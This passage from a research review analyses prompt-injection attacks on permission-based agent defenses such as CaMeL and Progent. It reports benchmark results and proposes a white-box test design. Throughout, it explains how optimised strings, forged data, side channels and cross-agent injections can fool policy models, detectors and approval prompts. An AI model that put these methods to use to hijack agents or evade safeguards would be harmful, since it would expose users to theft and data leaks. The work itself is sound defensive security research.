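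This result shows that gradient attacks can affect a system with a fixed plan, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Pixel values, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts, and CaMeL-NOVA had no policies to check the values the model returned. Even so, the attack could only steer the agent through actions already in its plan. One false answer can be enough to misuse a routine step such as closing a cookie notice, but the researchers expect that diverting a bank transfer would take several coordinated false answers.

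Fixed code can also limit the damage by restricting what the quarantined model may return. If the system accepts only one of $n$ listed values, the attacker can control at most

$$\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

of information per answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses this reasoning to justify treating an email's category as trusted once the software has matched it to a short list. Suppose the quarantined model has to pick the payee from a list of 16 existing suppliers. A perfect string gives the attacker four bits, enough to send the money to the wrong supplier but not to an account outside the list. If the model may return any ten-digit account number, the attacker controls about 33 bits and can choose any account. One bit can still do a lot of damage, though, if it answers a question such as whether to approve a loan.

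### One string for two models

When a language model writes or updates the policy from untrusted text, the string can affect $G$ as well. The attacker then needs the agent to propose the payment and the policy-writing model to permit it. If the two models produce their outputs separately, the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid s) = p_{\text{agent}}(s) \times p_{\text{policy}}(s)$$

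Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of two losses:

$$-\log P(\text{success} \mid s) = -\log p_{\text{agent}}(s) - \log p_{\text{policy}}(s)$$

A string that lowers one loss may raise the other. For example, forceful wording may get the agent to make the payment but lead the policy-writing model to forbid it. Wording that makes the payment look routine may not get the agent to make it. The numbers in this table are invented.

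| String optimised for | Agent proposes payment | Policy permits it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| The policy-writing model | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Both | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Narisetty and colleagues think this conflict may explain why their hand-written attack on Progent did not raise the success rate. They had disguised the malicious action as a routine step so that the policy-writing model would allow it, but the disguise probably made the agent less likely to carry it out.

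An attacker who must evade a detector while hijacking an agent faces a similar problem. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) describes adversarial strings trained to do both, against agents based on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The strings evaded detection well, and the paper suggests that future attacks should focus on influencing the agent more effectively.

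Gradients could help an attacker find a string that works well enough on both the agent and the policy-writing model. GCG can add the two models' gradients and shortlist token swaps that look good for both, as it does when optimising a universal string. This is simplest if the attacker has both models' weights and the models share a tokeniser. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy-writing model, and Narisetty and colleagues used the same small Qwen model for both. Using one model in both roles means an attacker needs only one set of weights, although the surrounding instructions still differ. If the policy-writing model is closed, the attacker would have to rely on black-box feedback or transfer to attack it.

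The attacker can also split the planted text into parts, some aimed at the agent and others at the policy-writing model. But each model reads the whole text, so the parts can still interfere with each other.

Progent makes the attack harder because its policy-writing model doesn't read every tool result and any expansion of the policy needs approval. A string that completely controls that model could still narrow the policy to exclude the real supplier, which would block the user's payment without stealing anything.

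False data may avoid the conflict. If the agent accepts a forged payment record as evidence that an account belongs to the supplier, the policy-writing model may well accept it too, and both will then treat the payment as part of the user's task. Results from Choi and colleagues support this, as AlignmentCheck, which screens the agent's actions, allowed 94 of the 108 data injections even though nobody had designed them to get past it. An attacker with a convincing forgery may need optimised tokens only to supply any persuasion the forgery lacks.

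### Asking the user

A system can ask a person, rather than a model, to approve the payment. No attacker can compute a gradient through a person's judgment, but attacker-written text may influence what that person sees.

Choi and colleagues found two ways in which a permission request can fail to reveal an attack. Claude in Chrome asked for permission before clicking but didn't say which element it would click, so users couldn't tell a genuine click from one the attacker had caused. The coding agents showed the command and their reasons for running it, but those reasons repeated the forged claim that a maintainer had recommended the command, so approving it would have seemed sensible. Automated warnings didn't help much either. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but identified the injected data as the cause in only one of them.

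An optimised string could make this worse by forcing the agent to write a particular explanation. This would be another two-loss problem, since the same string must produce both the harmful call and a convincing reason for it. A system can prevent forced explanations by having fixed code write the approval message from the call itself. For the bill, the message would show the account number, the amount, and a note that the number came from a file an outsider may have edited. The user would still have to know whether the account is correct.

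To limit confirmation fatigue, *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes asking for approval only for riskier actions. An agent could read public data without asking, ask for quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and require stronger approval before sending money or email. Fixed code can sort actions this way without reading the attacker's text.

### Side channels

Some attacks aim to extract private data instead of triggering a payment. A permission system can check everything the agent sends and still reveal a secret through something it doesn't check, such as how long a program takes or whether it fails. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency between values and the other through an error that the attacker could trigger. The developers also discussed a timing leak, which their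 implementation mitigates.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a program that leaks a secret number by contacting a website that many times. Anyone who can read the website's logs can count the visits and recover the number. Each request is harmless and contains no private data, so a policy that checks requests one at a time will allow them all.

Labels can also miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the flag as private when the program makes the change. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the flag stays public even though it now shows that the balance is high. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies this flaw in CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-agent version has it too.

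*The LLMbda Calculus* also describes a leak through CaMeL's retry loop. When a policy blocks a program, the software outside the interpreter tries again. Each attempt can reveal one bit about a secret through whether the policy blocks it. At one bit per attempt, a ten-digit number would take about 34 attempts.

*The LLMbda Calculus* proves a limit on such leaks for a single run in its own interpreter. If a program fails to finish with probability $d_1$ for one secret and $d_2$ for another, then

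$$\Delta \le \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two distributions of public results are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time for one secret and 4% for the other, $\Delta$ is at most 0.03. The limit applies to one run, so software that allows unlimited retries can still leak much more.

An adversarial string can't add a loop that leaks data to CaMeL's program, because the planning model never reads the string. It could make the quarantined model return a value that causes an error or selects a branch, but only where the program already allows this. To leak a secret, the attacker would usually need the quarantined model to behave differently for different secrets, so the optimiser would have to lower a separate loss for each. Gradients could make such an attack more reliable, but finding a program with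 the right flaw looks like the harder part.

### Harm without a tool call

A gate on actions doesn't protect the user from a false answer. If the user asks for a contract summary, a planted instruction could make the model leave out a penalty clause or tell the user to forward the contract to an outside address. The user might then do what the gate would have stopped the agent from doing. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from what the system is meant to prevent.

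The 12% ceiling doesn't apply here, because the attack succeeds as soon as the model produces the text. The attacker can use GCG or any of its successors directly, much as in a jailbreak. Labels can help if the system also applies them to its answers. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover unsafe data in the agent's final answer, so that the software could block it. But blocking every answer based on untrusted text would prevent the agent from summarising an outsider's document. A warning about the information's source would interfere less, though the user might ignore it.

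### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

Permitting fewer actions is an easy way to lower the limit on what an attack can do, but some tasks require the agent to act on what an outsider wrote. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They say the deepest open problem for this kind of defense is deciding which of these tasks can be made secure.

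Two versions of a bill from a new supplier could be identical except that one has the supplier's account number and the other has the attacker's. If the gate has no other information about the supplier, it has no basis for permitting one payment and blocking the other. The attacker only needs to change the account number, without using an optimised string or even an injected instruction.

Strict policies can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In tests by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL's strict mode stopped every data injection but completed only 36.5% of user tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Progent completed 81.4% but let 22.2% of the attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

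More capable models may be less limited by having to plan in advance, but they still can't tell whether an unfamiliar account number belongs to the supplier.

If neither the request nor an authorised source supplies a value, COBRA asks the user for it while making the plan, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have changed. For a new supplier, the customer would have to get the account number without relying on the bill, such as by calling the supplier on a phone number found elsewhere.

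## Adaptive tests of permission-based defenses and what a white-box test requires

Developers of permission systems have mostly tested them with injections written before the systems existed. A few researchers have since run adaptive tests with hand-written attacks or black-box search. Progent and CaMeL held up well in these tests on AgentDojo, but permission systems did much worse on benchmarks with more open-ended tasks. The attacker had no access to gradients in any of these tests.

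Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, calls attackers defense-adaptive if they know about the defense, and iterative-adaptive if they refine an attack through repeated attempts on the target. The two main tests of permission systems each gave the attacker only one of these advantages. Narisetty and colleagues designed an attack around Progent's most exposed part but didn't revise it after failures. The automated attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) revises its injections after every attempt but has no information about which defense it faces.

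### A hand-written attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy-writing model. They took eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office settings, paired them with every attacker goal, and ran the study three times. The standard attack was AgentDojo's hand-written injection, which is written to look like an important message from the user. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, so that the policy-writing model would add it to the policy.

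The table gives average percentages, with utility under attack.

| Setting | ASR, no defense | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

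Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its undefended level, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. The office tasks don't test Progent's security, because the agent ignored the injections there even with no defense. Many of those tasks only ask the agent to read something and summarise it, and the small model just answered the question. On the banking and Slack tasks alone, the average success rate was about 39% with no defense, 6% for the standard attack on Progent, and 4% for the adaptive attack on Progent.

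On banking, the adaptive attack's success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than the standard attack's. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the increase as within one standard deviation, but it is slightly larger than that. With 72 banking cases in each run, the rates correspond to only about eight successes in 216 attempts for the adaptive attack and four for the standard one.

The adaptive attack may have been weak. Disguising the action probably made the agent less likely to carry it out. Narisetty and colleagues ran only the standard attack on an agent with no defense, not the adaptive one, so the 2.6% could be due to Progent blocking the malicious calls or to the agent rarely proposing them. They also used a single template. In addition, an agent that completes fewer than half of its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too.

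All four authors work for LaunchSafe, which builds its agent-security products on this kind of defense. They disclose most of these limits and say the result is consistent with permission checks being harder to break than detectors, but does not prove that they are.

Shi and colleagues also attacked Progent's policy-writing model. In an early version of their paper, this raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 2.2% to 4.0%. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a later version reports rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% across several attacks, with GPT-4o and automatic approval of policy changes. The solver therefore blocked nothing, as in Progent's main tests, and these low rates don't show what a better attack on the two models could do.

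A small test of a different system had a similar result. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a check outside the model decides which text has the authority to trigger an action. An attacker driven by Gemma 4 31B, an open reasoning model, tried 12 times to authorise an action and failed every time, although it sometimes got the model to do a different task, such as writing a haiku. Twelve attempts are too few to measure a low success rate, since an attack that works 20% of the time would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

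### Searching for injections with AutoDojo

AutoDojo automates the trial and error that was missing from the hand-written attack on Progent. For each attacker goal, it works as follows.

1. The software tries several existing injections on the defended agent and counts how many user tasks each one hijacks.
2. An attacker model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best injections with their scores and guesses what kind of defense is active.
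3. The attacker model writes one new injection, usually by changing or combining earlier ones.
4. The software tests the new injection and adds it to the list.

Steps 2 to 4 run six times. The attacker sees only the number of successes, and a single injection has to work for every user task in which the agent reads the same text. This is fairly realistic, since someone who plants text in a bill doesn't know exactly what the customer will ask.

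Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses and five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. They left out the office tasks because in more than half of the cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The table shows some of the GPT-4o-mini results, in percent.

| Defense | Utility, no attack | ASR, fixed injection | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
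| PIGuard, a classifier | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injections | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PIGuard stopped every attack that used the fixed injection but let through more than a quarter of AutoDojo's injections. Progent's attack success rate barely changed between the two. CaMeL was the most secure of the ten defenses, with an attack success rate of at most 1.8% on any model, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. With CaMeL, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed well under half as many tasks as it did undefended.

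DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance but uses a language model to judge departures from the plan. AutoDojo succeeded against it more than twice as often as the fixed injection did on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its success rate never exceeded 9.0%, but the increase fits the idea that a permission system is weakest where a model makes the decision.

The 7.7% success rate against Progent is a lower bound on what this attacker could do. To save money, Ma and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as Progent's policy-writing model while optimising the injections, then switched to GPT-4o for the final test. They also required AutoDojo to return a new injection, even when an existing one had scored better. The budget was also small, but this may not have mattered much, because doubling it to 12 rounds raised the success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%. Four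 of the six authors also built ROPE, so they had a stake in one of the defenses they tested.

More information didn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker model PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each injection had failed, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The new injections passed the filter more often but got the agent to act on them less often. The disguised attack on Progent seems to have had the same problem.

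### How precisely the user asks

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a request to change an address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a file, such as a request to pay the bill from December 2023. A few leave the action itself to outside content, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The table gives AutoDojo's success rate with GPT-4o-mini, in percent.

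| Defense | Everything specified | Details left to outside content | Action left to outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 60.5 | 79.2 |
| PIGuard | 17.3 | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| Progent | 3.1 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| ROPE | 3.1 | 4.6 | 8.3 |

An agent with no defense or with PIGuard was easier to attack when the request was vaguer. In one run on the bill task, PIGuard removed most of the fixed injection, and the attack failed. AutoDojo then wrote the attack as ordinary billing information, with a new payee account and an amount due. PIGuard passed the bill unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

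The results for permission systems depended less on how the request was worded. On the banking tasks with GPT-4o-mini, Progent let through 10.4% of AutoDojo's attacks, while CaMeL and ROPE let through none. This matches what would be expected in the bill example, because CaMeL and ROPE check where the account number came from, while Progent checks only the tool call.

Ma and colleagues attribute Progent's low attack success rate on the vaguest requests to its policies, which often allow only tools that read data. Under such a policy, an injection can't trigger a payment, but the agent can't make one for the user either. But with DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent, AutoDojo still succeeded against Progent in five of the 24 cases (20.8%) where the user had left the action open. With so few cases, the true rate is very uncertain.

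### Tasks that are harder to write rules for

AgentDyn, the benchmark on which ROPE did well earlier, has 60 user tasks involving code repositories, shopping and everyday errands. Narisetty and colleagues cite it as evidence that permission systems assign the wrong policies and block too much in realistic tasks. Ma and colleagues also ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn. Without an attack, Progent's utility was again only 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 1.7%, compared with 36.7% for the undefended agent.

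Blocking more did not make Progent much safer. AutoDojo succeeded against it 12.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, a higher rate than on AgentDojo. On the everyday tasks, Progent let the agent complete only one in 20 user tasks but still allowed 28.5% of the attacks. A policy can block actions the user needs while still permitting those an attacker needs.

CaMeL did even worse on utility. Ma and colleagues didn't run it on AgentDyn because it needs detailed policies for each setting. They report that AgentDyn's developers found it completed none of the tasks with any model, and that no attack succeeded. ROPE best balanced utility and security, with 43.3% utility and a 2.9% attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini.

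An in-band defense can look better than a permission system on such tasks. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), trained a detector partly on paraphrased injections. On AgentDyn, the detector kept AutoDojo's success rate below 10%, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with the permission systems they compared. But AutoDojo has no access to the detector's gradients. An attacker with the detector's weights could include its score in the loss, as Turbal and colleagues did with Llama Guard, so this advantage might not hold in a white-box test.

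### Two gates for shell commands

The strongest evidence against permission checks comes from agents that use the command line. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 40 long tasks, such as fixing software and managing files, in which every action is a shell command. They built simplified versions of Progent and CaMeL for this setting. The Progent version splits each command into parts and checks them against a list of allowed operations. The CaMeL version only checks what each command may do with data, using a policy based on the user's request, and omits the interpreter and quarantined model. The software replaces any blocked command with a harmless one.

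They tested both with 20 fixed attacks, using 200 cases for each model and defense. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | CaMeL-style gate | Progent-style gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 |

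Neither gate measurably reduced the rate on any model, and the only clear change was an increase. The Progent-style gate also cut GPT-4o-mini's utility from 54.0% to 17.0%. Meta-SecAlign, the in-band defense that did badly against adaptive attackers, lowered the rate from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The way Nguyen and colleagues counted successes may be part of the explanation. For these gates, they report results from a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and looks for any sign that the agent followed the injection. An agent that decides to upload a private key may therefore count as compromised even if the gate then blocks the upload. If so, the table mostly measures how often the agent was hijacked, which a gate isn't meant to prevent. INFUSE also has a measure that checks for evidence of actual harm, such as stolen files, but the published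 results for the two gates don't include it.

The gates may also have been ineffective in practice, because a task that requires Python or a download gives the attacker the same tools. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own shell versions, which lack many of the originals' protections.

INFUSE can also add GCG strings to its injections, but this is far from a white-box test of a gate. It optimises the strings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a general phrase of agreement as the target, and uses only 200 steps of 32 candidates, or 6,400 tests, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. If such strings failed against a gate, we would learn very little about how the gate would hold up against an attacker who has the agent's weights.

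### From one agent to the next

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed, using three agents running GPT-5.2, that an injection can pass from one CaMeL agent to another inside an instruction. In their example, the user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the records to an outside address. A coordinating agent gets the records from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarise them, and puts the summary in its instruction to a third agent that sends messages.

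The first two agents follow the same programs with or without the injection. But the third agent's planning model receives the summary as part of the input it treats as its user's request. It writes a program that sends the Slack message and then emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general under mild assumptions. If a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data affect an agent's plan, even when each agent is secure on its own. Their separate data channel prevents this because the interpreter rejects any instruction to another agent if the instruction depends on a tool's output.

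The weakness was rare in their benchmark tests. When each agent had its own CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of 949 cases with GPT-4.1, 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none with the other three models. One of those three was GPT-5.5, whose result can't be used to judge CaMeL because the attacks also failed without it. The benchmark's injections weren't written to cross between agents, so an attacker who designed them to do so might succeed much more often. In the job applicant example, the injected instruction had to remain in the quarantined model's summary. A white-box attacker could use the token-forcing loss to make the quarantined model copy the instruction into the summary word for word.

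### What needs an optimiser and what doesn't

If a gate's policy is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, a tester can test the gate without attacking a model. The tester submits the attacker's tool call directly to the gate, as though the agent had been completely hijacked. Repeating this for every pair of user task and attacker goal gives an upper bound on attack success and takes very little compute. If a goal needs several steps, the tester has to submit the whole sequence of calls.

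The white-box attack is needed to test the models this check can't cover, such as a policy-writing model or a quarantined model. It also shows how close a real injection can get to the ceiling.

Progent is a good first target because it is open source and has both a fixed gate and a policy-writing model that reads tool results. The test should use three versions: one that never updates the policy, one that accepts every update, and one that rejects every expansion. Comparing them would show whether the policy-writing model allows additional attacks to succeed, and whether the solver prevents this.

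### Choosing the models and the loss

A white-box test needs open weights for both the agent and the policy-writing model. The agent must also be capable enough to complete the user's tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B often wasn't. GPT-OSS-20B is a sensible choice because the optimiser in *Heads of Security* can already force it to make exact tool calls. That study didn't test a permission system, so its high success rates show only how often the attack controlled the agent.

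The tester could first use GPT-OSS-20B in both roles, then repeat the test with a different policy-writing model. The first test is easier for the attacker, so a defense that fails it might still hold in the second.

Tool calls complicate the optimisation because, as *PIPETTE* points out, an agent alternates between generating text and calling tools, and gradients can't pass through the calls. *Heads of Security* avoids this problem by fixing the conversation up to the tool result that contains the injection, so the optimiser only has to force the next output. This would also work for Progent, at least for attacks that need a single tool call.

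The attacker would then optimise one string against both models by minimising the combined loss described earlier. One target would be the attacker's tool call, and the other would be a new policy that permits it. Varying the weight on each target would measure the trade-off between them, which the hand-written attack could not do. Many policies would permit the same payment, so the tester should try several as targets, including ones close to what the policy-writing model normally produces.

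Two details of Progent affect this loss. If the policy-writing model determines from the request and the call alone that the policy can stay as it is, it never receives the string, so the second target is irrelevant. The string also appears in two different prompts, so it must produce the intended tokens in both.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that an attack works, so the tester has to convert each attack string to text, run the agent with the gate in place, and check what happened. While developing the attack for *Heads of Security*, GPT-5.6-Sol produced one optimiser with an average loss of 0.245 that never triggered the attacker's call in six test cases. A later optimiser had a higher loss, 0.344, but succeeded in three of the six.

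### Comparisons that the test needs

The optimised attack should run against the same cases as several alternatives:

- AgentDojo's fixed injection, to connect the results with earlier studies;
- a strong black-box attack, such as TAP or AutoDojo, optimised against the exact models in the final test;
- the best black-box injection with optimised tokens added around it;
- a search that chooses its token swaps at random but uses the same loss and amount of computation.

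The random-search control is necessary because Hofer and colleagues found that random search could match GCG on agents. It is simple to set up for GCG because only the shortlist of candidate tokens changes. A control is harder to design for the optimiser in *Heads of Security*, which works with mixtures of tokens and follows the gradient directly for much of the search. A fair one would be a good gradient-free search, such as RAILS, with the same compute budget.

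The tester should also run every attack on the agent without the gate, to show whether a low success rate comes from the gate or from a poor injection. The hand-written attack on Progent lacked this comparison. The tester should also measure utility, preferably on AgentDyn as well as AgentDojo.

If an AI agent improves the optimiser, it should work on development cases separate from the test cases. *Heads of Security* used six development cases and ran the selected attack only once on the 100 test cases. The final report should also distinguish between success with any string found during the search, which is relevant if the attacker can try several, and success with the string the search finally returns, which is relevant if the attacker gets one attempt. On InjecAgent, the success rates against the attention gates were 90% and 84% respectively.

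### Counting three things separately

A single attack success rate would hide the cause of each success or failure. The tester should record, for every case:

- whether the agent proposed the attacker's call;
- whether the policy-writing model drafted a rule that would permit it, and whether the solver classed the change as an expansion;
- whether the call ran and caused the harm.

In a hypothetical test, the agent proposes the attacker's call in 80 of 100 cases. The initial policy permits the call in five of these. In another 20, the policy-writing model drafts a rule that would permit it, and the solver classifies 16 of those 20 changes as expansions. The attack succeeds in 25 cases if the system approves every update, and in nine if it rejects every expansion.

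The other four would point to a bug in the solver or in how the software applies updates, because narrowing a policy can't permit a call that the old policy forbade. An overall success rate of 9% would not reveal such a bug.

The test should also count requests for approval, as Narisetty and colleagues suggest in their protocol. An attack that triggers a request in every case may eventually get a careless user to approve one.

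For CaMeL and FIDES, the tester would target the value that the quarantined model returns instead of a policy change. For example, the attack could try to make the model return the attacker's account number. The test would record how often the model returned that number, how often the number reached the payment call, and how often the policy allowed the payment. Repeating the test with several policies would distinguish flaws in the policies from failures to track where the number came from.

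### How much computation it would take

*Heads of Security* allowed $10^{17}$ operations per case on GPT-OSS-20B. At the $10^{14}$ operations per second assumed earlier for one GPU, each case would take about 17 minutes, and a hundred cases would take about 28 GPU-hours.

Optimising against the agent and the policy-writing model together would roughly double this to 56 GPU-hours, if the two prompts are of similar length and both roles use GPT-OSS-20B. A control search with the same amount of compute would bring the total to about 111 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Black-box attacks and the final runs would add to this, but a university group could comfortably run the experiment.

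Larger models take much more compute. For Llama-3.3-70B, *Heads of Security* used $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations per case, which is about 14 GPU-hours at the same speed. Running a hundred cases against the agent alone would take eight GPUs a week. A universal string would also take more compute.

When few attacks succeed, a test needs many cases to show that the true success rate is low. If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 300 attacks, that upper limit falls to about 1%. AgentDojo's cases share user tasks and attacker goals, so they aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

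### What each outcome would show

The three counts separate results that would otherwise look alike.

| Hijacked proposals | Policy changes that would permit the action | Harmful actions that ran | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Few | The attack was too weak to test the gate |
| Many | Few | Few | The gate stopped a successful hijack |
| Many | Few | Many | The original policies were too broad, or the gate has a flaw |
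| Many | Many | Few | The attack controlled the policy-writing model, but the approval rules stopped most of the changes |
| Many | Many | Many | The attack defeated the system, probably through the policy-writing model |

The result in the second row would be much stronger evidence for Progent than the existing tests, though only for the models, policies and optimiser tested. For the result in the third row, checking the gate directly would show which explanation is right. If the policy already permitted the attacker's calls, the optimised string only made the agent more likely to make them, and the remedy is a narrower policy.

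Comparing the attacks would show how much access to the weights helps an attacker. If the gradient-based attack changed the policy far more often than the random and black-box searches, developers would have a good reason to keep untrusted text away from an open policy-writing model. If the random search did just as well, the attacker's advantage would come from measuring the loss, which still requires access to the model's probabilities. If AutoDojo matched both, keeping the weights secret would offer little protection, because an attacker could do the same damage by sending text and counting successes.
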